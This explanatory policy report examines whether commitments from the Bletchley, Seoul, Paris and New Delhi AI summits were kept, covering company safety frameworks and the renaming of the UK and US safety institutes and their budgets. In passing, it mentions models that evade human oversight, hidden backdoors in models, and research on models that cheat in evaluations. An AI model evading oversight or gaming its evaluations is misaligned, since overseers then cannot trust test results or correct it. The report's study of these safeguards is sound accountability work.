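# Were the AI summit pledges kept? Commitments from Bletchley Park to New Delhi and what became of them

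## What was promised at the summits, and what it means to keep a promise of this kind

The AI summits are international meetings where heads of government, ministers and company executives discuss advanced artificial intelligence and announce what they intend to do about it. The United Kingdom held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK and South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. France followed with the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and India with the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland is to host the next one in Geneva in 2027. Over time, the focus moved away from safety. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted fifteen references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, fourteen in Seoul's, six in the Paris statement and none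 in New Delhi's.

Much of what governments and companies agreed to at the summits is general principle, and it is hard to show that anyone has broken a principle. They also pledged some specific things, such as an institute, a report, a published policy or a sum of money, and readers can check whether they delivered them. In this report, "signatories" are the governments and companies that agreed to a document, and "follow-through" is what they did afterwards to carry out their pledges.

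### What the documents contain

Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration, published as the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), mainly expresses shared concern about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. A separate, shorter document, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), sets out the arrangements for testing such models. It covers a session of ten countries (China was not one of them), the EU and leading AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

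The testing document is more weakly worded than its reputation suggests. Participants "recognised the importance of" bringing governments and developers together to test the next generation of models. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in public testing capacity, and to share results where they can do so safely. The document does state that outside bodies should test models before release (pre-deployment testing) and after it. But no company committed to handing over a particular model by a particular date for a particular length of time. In the UK Government's bolder press release of the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models together before and after release. The number of promises the companies appear to have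 broken is therefore higher if they are judged by the press release than by the testing document.

Two other Bletchley pledges are firmer. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute, the first of several government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Its first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models, including those due for deployment in 2024. The countries present also agreed to support a "State of the Science" report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI.

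The Seoul summit produced three government documents, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces in full. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration and an annexed Statement of Intent, with a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for the science of AI safety. The annex gives no date, member list or budget for the network. The next day, ministers of 27 countries and the EU issued a statement on thresholds, which are stated levels of capability or risk beyond which a model counts as intolerable unless safeguards are in place. The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify these levels, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit. They named two kinds of severe risk: models that meaningfully help non-state actors to obtain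 chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight. The publicity again overstated the text. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the outcome as an agreement to develop shared thresholds, although the ministers had written of a plan and an ambition. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

The ministers also looked forward to the final version of Bengio's report before the French summit. This gave that pledge a deadline, which it did not have at Bletchley.

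Sixteen companies signed the other Seoul document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("the Seoul commitments"). They included Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates as well as the large American developers. Four more joined later. The UK Government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records its last additions on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

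In Paris, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed a statement that the United States and the UK declined to sign. According to the text released by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), founding members had launched a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support freely usable digital goods and technical assistance. Signatories also welcomed an observatory on the energy impact of AI, with the International Energy Agency, and the creation of a network of observatories on AI and jobs. The statement includes no sums of money. Governments, investors and funders announced the large sums people remember from Paris separately, around the time of the meeting.

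India's declaration has the most signatories of the four and requires the least of them. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported 88 endorsing countries and organisations. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's copy, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 89, and Singh and colleagues later counted 92 countries and two organisations. The United States, China, Russia and the UK all endorsed it. The declaration's operative phrase is "take note of", which appears six times and requires no further action from governments on items such as a charter on access to AI resources and a repository of successful uses.

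The companies' New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments are more specific. Singh and colleagues count thirteen developers as signatories, and The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among them, along with Indian firms such as Sarvam AI. According to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026), the companies promised to publish "statistical insights derived from anonymised, aggregated and taxonomized usage data" by the next summit, either themselves or through international projects. They also promised to evaluate their systems "on a subset of languages and cultural contexts", but may choose which tools, benchmarks and systems to use. As reported, the terms set no minimum number of languages and don't require the companies to publish the evaluation results. Neither promise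 concerns dangerous capabilities. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, criticised this omission in Nolan's report.

In New Delhi, investors also made promises with deadlines. The conglomerate Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years for AI and data infrastructure, and Adani pledged $100 billion for data centres by 2035.

| Summit | Who | Promise | By when | Could an outsider tell? |
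|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | UK | Safety institute with a working evaluation process | In time for models due in 2024 | Yes for the institute; for the tests, only if someone publishes them |
| Bletchley | Ten countries, the EU, AI companies | Work together on testing before and after release | No date | In part; no agreed number of models or depth of access |
| Bletchley | 28 countries, the EU | Support a scientific report | French summit (date added at Seoul) | Yes |
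| Seoul | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework | French summit, February 2025 | Yes |
| Seoul | The same companies | Do not develop or deploy a model whose risk stays above the threshold | Standing promise | Rarely; the evidence is inside the company |
| Seoul | Ten countries, the EU | International network of institutes | No date | Yes |
| Seoul | 27 countries, the EU | Proposals on thresholds for severe risk | Before the French summit | Yes, if published |
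| Paris | Founding members | Public-interest AI platform | Announced as launched | Yes for the platform; its effect is harder to see |
| Paris | Governments, investors, funders | Funding and investment, outside the statement | Varies | In part; an announcement is easier to find than a payment |
| New Delhi | About 90 governments and organisations | Take note of voluntary platforms and principles | No date | Almost nothing to check |
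| New Delhi | 13 companies | Publish usage statistics | Next summit, Geneva 2027 | Yes |
| New Delhi | The same companies | Evaluate models in more languages | No date | In part; companies choose the languages and tests |
| New Delhi | Reliance, Adani | $110 billion; $100 billion | Seven years; 2035 | In part, and late |

### The eight paragraphs of the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are the most detailed pledge in the series. The text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), opens with the only item that has a deadline, an undertaking by each company to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the summit in France. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates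 AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Eight numbered paragraphs in the Seoul text then describe what the companies will do.

- Paragraph I: assess the risks of a model across its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Companies should also consider the results of internal and external evaluations, again "as appropriate".
- Paragraph II: set out thresholds, check whether a model has crossed them and how close it is, explain how the company arrived at them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Trusted outsiders should have a say, including home governments "as appropriate".
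- Paragraph III: explain how the company will choose and apply safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- Paragraph IV: set out the procedure for a model that reaches a threshold, and go on developing or deploying only if the company assesses that the remaining risk would stay below it.
- Paragraph V: keep investing in the ability to do all of this, and keep checking whether the safeguards are good enough.
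- Paragraph VI: adhere to paragraphs I to V, with assigned roles and sufficient resources.
- Paragraph VII: tell the public how implementation is going, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. Companies should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors, such as home governments, "as appropriate".
- Paragraph VIII: explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

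The words "as appropriate" occur four times, and three concern the involvement of outsiders: the use of evaluation results, the government's say in setting thresholds, and the sharing of confidential details. The text lets the company decide what is appropriate. Paragraph VIII is even looser, since a company can satisfy it by explaining that no outsider is involved.

The strongest sentence in the document has no such qualifier. At the end of paragraph IV, companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The weakness of this pause pledge is that the company itself sets the threshold, measures the model and estimates how much risk remains after safeguards, so a company with a very high threshold may never come close to having to pause. The UK Government's press summary said companies would hold back models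 "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated", but did not mention that this depends on the company's own threshold and assessments.

The commitments also allow the companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to evolve as the science develops, provided that the companies publish updates with their reasons. On a broad reading, this covers everything in the numbered paragraphs, including the pause pledge, so a company could drop that pledge without breaking the commitments if it published an explanation. On a narrower reading, only the methods may change, because the text treats the approaches as means to three outcomes, the first of which is that companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks". A revision that left a company unable to manage severe risks would then break the commitments, however candid the explanation. The narrower reading fits the words better,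 though nobody has the authority to settle the matter. Under either reading, the duty to publish a framework by the French summit is unaffected, because it is in the opening sentence, outside the numbered paragraphs.

The definition of a frontier model matters as much as any of these clauses, because the commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced in existence. A signatory whose models trail the leading ones can therefore argue that the commitments require very little of it.

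### Existence, adequacy, adherence

Follow-through on texts like these has three levels, and a signatory can reach one without reaching the next, so asking only whether it kept the promise is too coarse.

The lowest level is existence: the institute has opened, the framework is online, the report is out. A search usually settles it.

The next question is whether what was delivered is adequate for its purpose. Sometimes the pledge sets the standard. Under the Seoul commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, so a framework whose thresholds are too vague to test falls short of the pledge itself. In other cases, such as the language evaluations promised in New Delhi, the standard has to come from experts, who may disagree. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, warned that these evaluations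 could become a "box-checking exercise", because existing tests barely cover many languages and often consist of translated English material. In their example, a health test translated from English may miss what Indian users would ask about tuberculosis. A company could run such a test and truthfully report that it had evaluated its model in another language.

At the highest level, the signatory follows through on what it set up. For a company, this means adherence to its own published framework. For a government, it means that the institute does the testing ministers founded it to do, or that the money announced reaches the project.

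Suppose a company publishes a framework in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit. The framework sets a clear threshold for help with biological weapons and commits the company to testing every new model against it before release. In June a rival releases a better product, and the company releases its own model at once and tests it two weeks later. The framework may be a good one, but the company has not followed it. If the company had amended the framework in May to allow testing after release, and published its reasons, the same release would have complied, and the complaint would have been that the framework was inadequate. Judging whether a company followed its framework therefore requires knowing which version was in force when it released the model.

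### No legal force and no appointed checker

None of the summit documents is legally binding. The Seoul commitments are "voluntary" in their first sentence, and the New Delhi declaration refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". At Bletchley and in Paris, governments stated political intentions, using verbs such as "resolve", "plan" and "look forward", and attached no penalties. Any legal penalties that companies face come from legislation, not from the summit texts.

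The documents also name no body to check whether signatories did what they pledged. Safety institutes test models, which is different from auditing pledges. Under paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments, a home government may receive confidential information, but it has no duty to ask for it or to publish a finding. The Asia Group, a consultancy, expects companies to report progress on the New Delhi commitments through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework. That would not be a check either, because the framework is voluntary and organisations describe their own practices (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, 2026).

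At Bletchley, Sunak argued that the public should not rely on AI companies to "mark their own homework", and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, warned that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". Six months later, the Seoul commitments still left companies to do most of the assessment of their own compliance. Outside researchers and campaign groups have since taken on some of that work through scorecards, which turn the available evidence into verdicts, percentages or grades. They can use public documents to establish whether a promised measure exists and to argue about whether it is adequate, but to judge whether companies follow it, they depend largely on what the companies choose to disclose.

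## Founding safety institutes, then renaming and refocusing them

Governments mostly founded the safety institutes they had talked about. The UK launched its own at Bletchley, and the United States created one under President Joe Biden. The signatories of the Seoul Declaration agreed to create or expand such institutes. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, written in late 2024, lists seven countries with one: the UK, the US, South Korea, Canada, Japan, Singapore and France. The EU took part through its AI Office, which had already begun technical cooperation with the US institute. Brookings considered the institutes the most concrete result of the summits so far.

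Since then, the British institute has changed its name once and the American one twice, and both have new tasks. They still exist, but it is harder to tell whether they are still the bodies that governments promised.

### Units of government, and a network between them

None of the seven institutes was a regulator when Brookings described them. Such an institute can ask a company for access to a model, test it and report the results, but cannot order the company to hand over the model or delay a release.

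The UK's institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the Department of Commerce. Placing the institutes inside government departments let both governments set them up quickly, but also made them easy to change. In 2025 a minister in each country renamed and redirected its institute by announcing the change.

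The international network of institutes that governments had announced at Seoul first met six months later, in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the meeting in San Francisco. In late 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. By then the UK and the US had both dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes.

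The network meets the Seoul pledge as written, because the pledge was only to develop one. Under its new name, the network has also issued a set of key practices and open questions on measurement, which NIST includes in its list of publications. Brookings had argued that for the network to make AI safer, members would need to agree on risk thresholds and on how to test models and verify the results. The network's document is an early step towards such agreement, since it still leaves some measurement questions open.

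### The UK: from safety to security

Rishi Sunak gave the UK institute a broad remit. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme ones. By early 2025 the remit covered crime and national security, AI's wider effects on society, the possibility of AI becoming autonomous, and whether safety measures work.

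The institute acted on the social part of this remit. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that it had looked at how AI could manipulate public opinion and how its use by transport or emergency services could reinforce biases. It had also invited applications for research grants on these topics.

The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February, three days after the Paris summit closed. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it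 had focused on security from the start.

Taken literally, Kyle's two messages conflict. If the institute had been working on bias and was now going to stop, its work was changing.

Ten days later Kyle explained the decision to Parliament in two documents. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which rules those subjects out for the future. His written statement of the same day, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), suggests they were never central. It said that the team's work "doesn't centre on" them and that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

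The statement that the institute's work "won't change" is roughly true of most of that work. Even Meyer, who criticized the change, described societal risks as only a "partial focus" of the old institute. The exception is research on social harms, which Sunak had asked for and the institute had offered to fund.

Kyle said his department would deal with bias in other ways. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance is meant to ensure that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly. As he described them, neither involves testing frontier models for bias, which a safety institute with access to those models could have done.

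Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research group that studies AI, objected that the government had "explicitly cut out" bias from the scope of its own institute. He said this risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", including harms the government had committed to tackling through the institute. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that the public could turn against AI if the government did nothing about such risks. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact argued that if the government stopped examining the data companies use to train their models, the most powerful internet platforms would make decisions about that data by themselves.

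Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, was more worried about the security work. The institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory at a time when large AI companies were moving into military and national security uses. She welcomed the signs that it might investigate the risks, such as adversaries extracting sensitive training data from a model. But she warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could clear systems for use before they were ready, and said that evaluation had to be insulated from partnerships with industry. The government announced one such partnership alongside the renaming, an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its assistant Claude in public services, which made the UK a possible customer of a company whose models its institute was supposed to test.

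The renamed institute kept in its remit both of the severe risks that ministers had named at Seoul, weapons and the loss of human oversight. Meyer's early criticism that it no longer appeared to be focusing on AI escaping human control now looks mistaken. In both documents to Parliament, Kyle cited Yoshua Bengio's scientific report and said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the UK could not afford to ignore this. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the developer makes them openly available.

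Meyer saw the change as part of a British effort to align with President Donald Trump. The UK had just joined the US in refusing to sign the Paris statement, and Kyle's talk of helping to "unleash AI and grow the economy" resembled Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris. The timing fits Meyer's explanation but doesn't prove it. Kyle explained the change by saying that the public expected such a body to deal with serious security risks. The government said the Paris statement offered too little "practical clarity" about global governance and did not address harder questions about national security.

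### The US: two new names

The American government changed its institute's purpose more than the British government did. On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", although the institute had no power to regulate anyone, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

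The centre stayed inside NIST and became the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. Lutnick's department gave it six tasks:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons;
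- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition;
- look for security flaws and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden means of triggering behaviour that the user doesn't expect;
- coordinate evaluations with other parts of government, including the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies;
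- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and help to ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said this continued the institute's "core mission under a new name". That description fits the first, second and fifth tasks. The third and fourth add competition with other countries, though checking a foreign model for backdoors is still a kind of safety testing.

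The sixth task is harder to fit into that description, because it makes the centre an advocate for the companies whose models it tests. If the centre found a serious weakness in a leading American model while the EU was considering stricter rules, publishing the finding would serve the second task but make the sixth more difficult. The sixth task is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul Statement of Intent, in which the US and other governments presented safety science as a shared project.

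The centre was renamed a second time, almost certainly because of an executive order on terminology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that on 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By the next day, NIST had retitled its general page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017). By mid-October, when the US National Security Agency announced joint guidance with the centre, it used the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) (NSA, 2026). The centre's name therefore appears to have changed within about two and a half weeks of the order.

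The new name could easily mislead. "Superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities, as *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains. The executive order instead applies the term to whatever US law already defines as AI, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Unlike the 2025 renaming, the 2026 one did not come with a new remit. The centre's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the six tasks of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

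### The dispute over the US centre's independence

By the time of its second renaming, the centre's leadership was unstable. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

In November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent leader, that it had stopped publishing its research, and that the administration had recently asked its officials to report informally to a White House office (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The last claim came from two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre, but pointed to Trump's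 new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

Critics fear that the White House could politicise the centre's decisions and that officials could alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would do this kind of work. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre, which has a budget of $10 million a year, more prominence and perhaps more money.

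Both sides could be right, since a centre can gain influence and lose freedom at the same time. It was never strictly independent of the administration, because NIST belongs to a department whose head the president appoints. An informal line to the White House is still a change for the worse. A formal one would at least let Congress and the public see who is entitled to review a report and who decides whether to release it. The White House also has a stake in the results, because in September Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration has not said how it will monitor them. A finding by the centre that a company was failing to police itself would embarrass the White House as well as the company.

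The centre still publishes some work, so the claim that it has stopped is too broad. NIST's list of its output includes assessments of three Chinese models from 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 came out only in August. The list also includes joint work with the UK institute and the October guidance with the NSA on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation. On 24 November, after the Associated Press report, the centre asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

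Further down, the Associated Press report says more narrowly that members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. This is more consistent with the list. In 2024 the American and British institutes published the results of their joint pre-release test of an American company's model. In 2026, every listed assessment of a named model that the centre issued alone was of a Chinese model. The centre still publishes, but it has said little publicly about the American models that most people in the US use.

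### When a refocused institute still keeps the promise

None of the summit documents specifies what an institute must be called, which harms it must study or how independent of ministers it must be. It would be too lenient to count a government's promise as kept whenever some public body tests advanced models, because that body could test them thoroughly and then hide every result the government disliked. It helps to assess an institute's name, remit, work, independence and publications separately.

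An institute's name matters least. The American centre replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" in its name without changing any of its tasks, though a name may affect who applies to work at an institute or which foreign partners trust it.

The fairest way to judge each institute's remit is against what its founding government promised at home and the two severe risks that ministers named at Seoul, which were chemical and biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. The UK covers both risks but has dropped some of its domestic promises, so Birtwistle has a good argument against Sunak's successors and a weaker one about the summit pledges. The US lists chemical and biological weapons among its centre's priorities, but not models that evade oversight. The list begins with "such as", so it could include them, and the centre has published research on a related problem, models that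 cheat in evaluations. Even so, the phrase "demonstrable risks" poorly describes a danger that people want to detect before it can be demonstrated.

No government pledged at the summits to make its institute independent. Sunak wanted public testing so that companies would not be marking their own homework, but this works only if the tester can report that a company has failed. Ministers can reasonably choose what an institute studies, as Kyle did when he dropped bias and added criminal misuse. It is much more serious if they influence what it finds or whether its findings become public. Critics of the British institute have complained about its scope and its closeness to industry. Critics of the American one fear interference with its findings, although the Associated Press report describes a reporting line that would make interference possible, not an instance of it.

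The governments at Bletchley planned to share test results where they could do so safely. That condition allows them to withhold a method for making a weapon, but it is a poor excuse for publishing assessments of foreign models and not of domestic ones.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISI, then CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Changed; no pledge broken | Changed twice; no pledge broken |
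| Remit | Mostly kept: both Seoul risks remain, social harms dropped | Partly kept: weapons and cyber risks remain, promotion of US industry added |
| Work | Kept: still testing, including with the US | Kept: still evaluating models and writing guidance |
| Independence | Partial: a minister sets its priorities, and the government has partnerships with AI companies | Weak: no permanent head, reported informal line to the White House, duty to defend US firms abroad |
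| Publication | Mostly kept: open testing tools and joint results | Partly kept: guidance and assessments of Chinese models, little on American ones |

The British scores for work and publication are based on less evidence than the American ones. That evidence is the joint work with the US centre and Inspect, which the UK institute released in 2024 as a free platform for evaluating models.

There is a strong case that the UK institute continued its original work. It kept the subjects that the summits were mainly about, and the minister extended its testing to models from any country. The claim that the UK abandoned its promise depends on Sunak's broader description of the institute. The government did withdraw part of what he had offered, but it did so openly and told Parliament where it intended to deal with bias instead.

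In the US, people who see continuity can point out that the centre survived a change of president, stayed in a technical agency and kept its role of testing models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that the company finds it useful, though OpenAI might also prefer a small voluntary tester to a regulator. Those who see abandonment have better evidence than their British counterparts. The US centre has a written duty to fight foreign regulation, has had a year of unstable leadership and has focused its assessments heavily on China. But "abandoned" is too strong for a centre that still evaluates models for dangerous capabilities. The US has kept its promise to have an institute, but has weakened the institute's ability to tell the public when an American company's model is unsafe. The best evidence that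 this ability has survived would be a critical assessment of a leading American model, published in full under the centre's own name.

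## Money and staff of the safety institutes compared with what was announced

The Bletchley text did not specify how much countries should spend on public testing of AI models, so their spending can't be checked against it. Their spending is better judged by comparing what each government later said it would spend on its safety institute with what it then budgeted.

The UK has budgeted what it announced in 2025, about £60 million a year until 2030. This is less than the institute had in 2025/26, but in October 2026 ministers promised it more. The American centre was still getting only $10 million a year in November 2026, although the administration and members of Congress had both proposed larger sums.

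This comparison covers only these two countries. We have not checked official figures for Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France, India or the EU AI Office. We also have not checked the American centre's budget before fiscal year 2026, its headcount, or how the 2025 federal staff cuts affected it.

### Announced, appropriated, allocated and spent

A government announces a sum of public money, often in a press release. The legislature then appropriates money, which gives the government legal permission to spend it. A department allocates some of that money to a particular body, which spends it on salaries, computers and grants. The sum can shrink at any stage. A press release normally comes out before the legislature has voted or the department has divided up its budget, so it can only give the announced figure.

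The US has a further stage, called authorisation. Congress can pass a law that creates a programme and limits how much it may receive, but the programme gets nothing until Congress separately appropriates the money.

An agency may have to wait to spend its money even after an appropriation. In March 2026, two officials of NIST, the American centre's parent agency, reported that the executive branch was still reviewing the agency's fiscal 2026 spending plan (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). Almost half of the American fiscal year, which begins in October, had passed by then.

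The UK institute has belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and Parliament votes on the department's budget totals, not separately on the institute's share. In a memorandum on its 2026/27 budget, DSIT (2026) listed £60 million for the institute in a table that it said was not "a firm spending commitment". The department can therefore give the institute more or less than this during the year without seeking Parliament's approval for the institute's share.

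Figures for money actually spent come out last and are the hardest to find. In its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request, for example, DSIT said it had spent £27.7 million on the Bletchley summit, almost half of what the institute now gets in a year.

### The UK: £240 million is £60 million a year

When Rishi Sunak launched the British institute, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* reported that he was committed to investing in the safe development of AI "for the rest of the decade". That wording doesn't specify an amount or strictly require the money to go to the institute. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) described the taskforce that came before the institute as "investing more than any other nation".

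The Labour government's June 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, included £240 million for the institute, according to *Spending Review* in Civil Service World.

Four months later, DSIT (2025) published research plans that spread the £240 million evenly over four financial years, from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The institute would get £60 million a year. DSIT had allocated it £66 million for 2025/26, so the new settlement was a 9% cut.

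The cut grew when the department added to the 2025/26 budget. In February, DSIT (2026) put the final figure for that year at £69 million, so the drop to £60 million is 13%. Keeping the institute at £69 million for four years would have cost £276 million, £36 million more than the settlement provides. If prices rose by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would be worth about £56.5 million in 2026/27 prices.

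The government did announce the £240 million, put it in DSIT's plans and budget the first £60 million on schedule. The plans run to March 2030, so a Labour government is more or less keeping a Conservative prime minister's promise to invest for the rest of the decade. But the money was meant to "maintain current operations", according to the plans, and a reader who saw only the headline could easily have taken it for an increase.

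The institute's spending in its first years is much harder to determine. For 2024/25 the department recorded no research spending by the institute, explaining that it "was established at the start of 2025-26". But the institute had existed since November 2023 and was already testing models in 2024. Most likely, it only got its own line in the department's research budget in 2025. Whatever the reason, the recorded figure can't be used to check whether the government funded the institute as Sunak had promised.

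In October 2026 HM Treasury announced "an additional £120 million investment" in the institute (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). It did not say how many years the money would cover, although it gave the funding for another item in the package, research on how AI will change jobs, as "£10 million per year". Spread over the three financial years from 2027/28, the £120 million would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year, but over six years it would add only £20 million a year. Even so, the extra sum is more than three times the £36 million needed to undo the cut, so the institute should end up better off unless the money arrives very slowly or replaces existing funding.

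Andy Burnham's new government has also decided to disband DSIT, the department that houses the institute and planned to pay the £240 million. The reorganisation does not in itself cancel that funding. Computer Weekly reported that members of the House of Lords had asked what would happen to science and technology funding while DSIT's successor was being set up. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, thought this would take a year, and said "12 months is an eternity in AI". He wanted reassurance that the institute could keep up its momentum.

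There is less evidence on staff, but it is more encouraging. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team and said the next government should let it recruit the people it needed, Research Professional News reported. By July 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT's annual report (2026), and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Its total headcount is higher because it also has policy, operations and strategy teams.

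In November 2026, the AI Security Institute's website still listed an outdated funding figure of £66 million per financial year, the amount DSIT had first allocated for the previous year.

### The US: a small budget and several larger proposals

President Trump's administration wanted to shrink NIST, the American centre's parent agency. NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requested $831.9 million for the whole agency, a cut of about $628 million. Congress refused and provided $1.85 billion, more than twice the request.

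Little of this was for testing frontier models. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill* quotes Congress's statement on how NIST should use the money. NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million on expanding its AI work through the centre. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have given the centre less and still done as Congress asked.

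For fiscal 2027 the administration changed its approach to the centre and asked to raise its funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to a budget presentation of June 2026 (NIST, 2026). (The starting figure is slightly above Congress's maximum, perhaps because the centre also draws on other NIST money.) The administration still sought to cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, which could affect the centre because it may need the agency's measurement scientists. NIST said the increase would promote the adoption of American AI abroad and America's "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", so not all of the extra $17 million should be counted as money for safety testing.

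On 25 June 2026 the US House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all.

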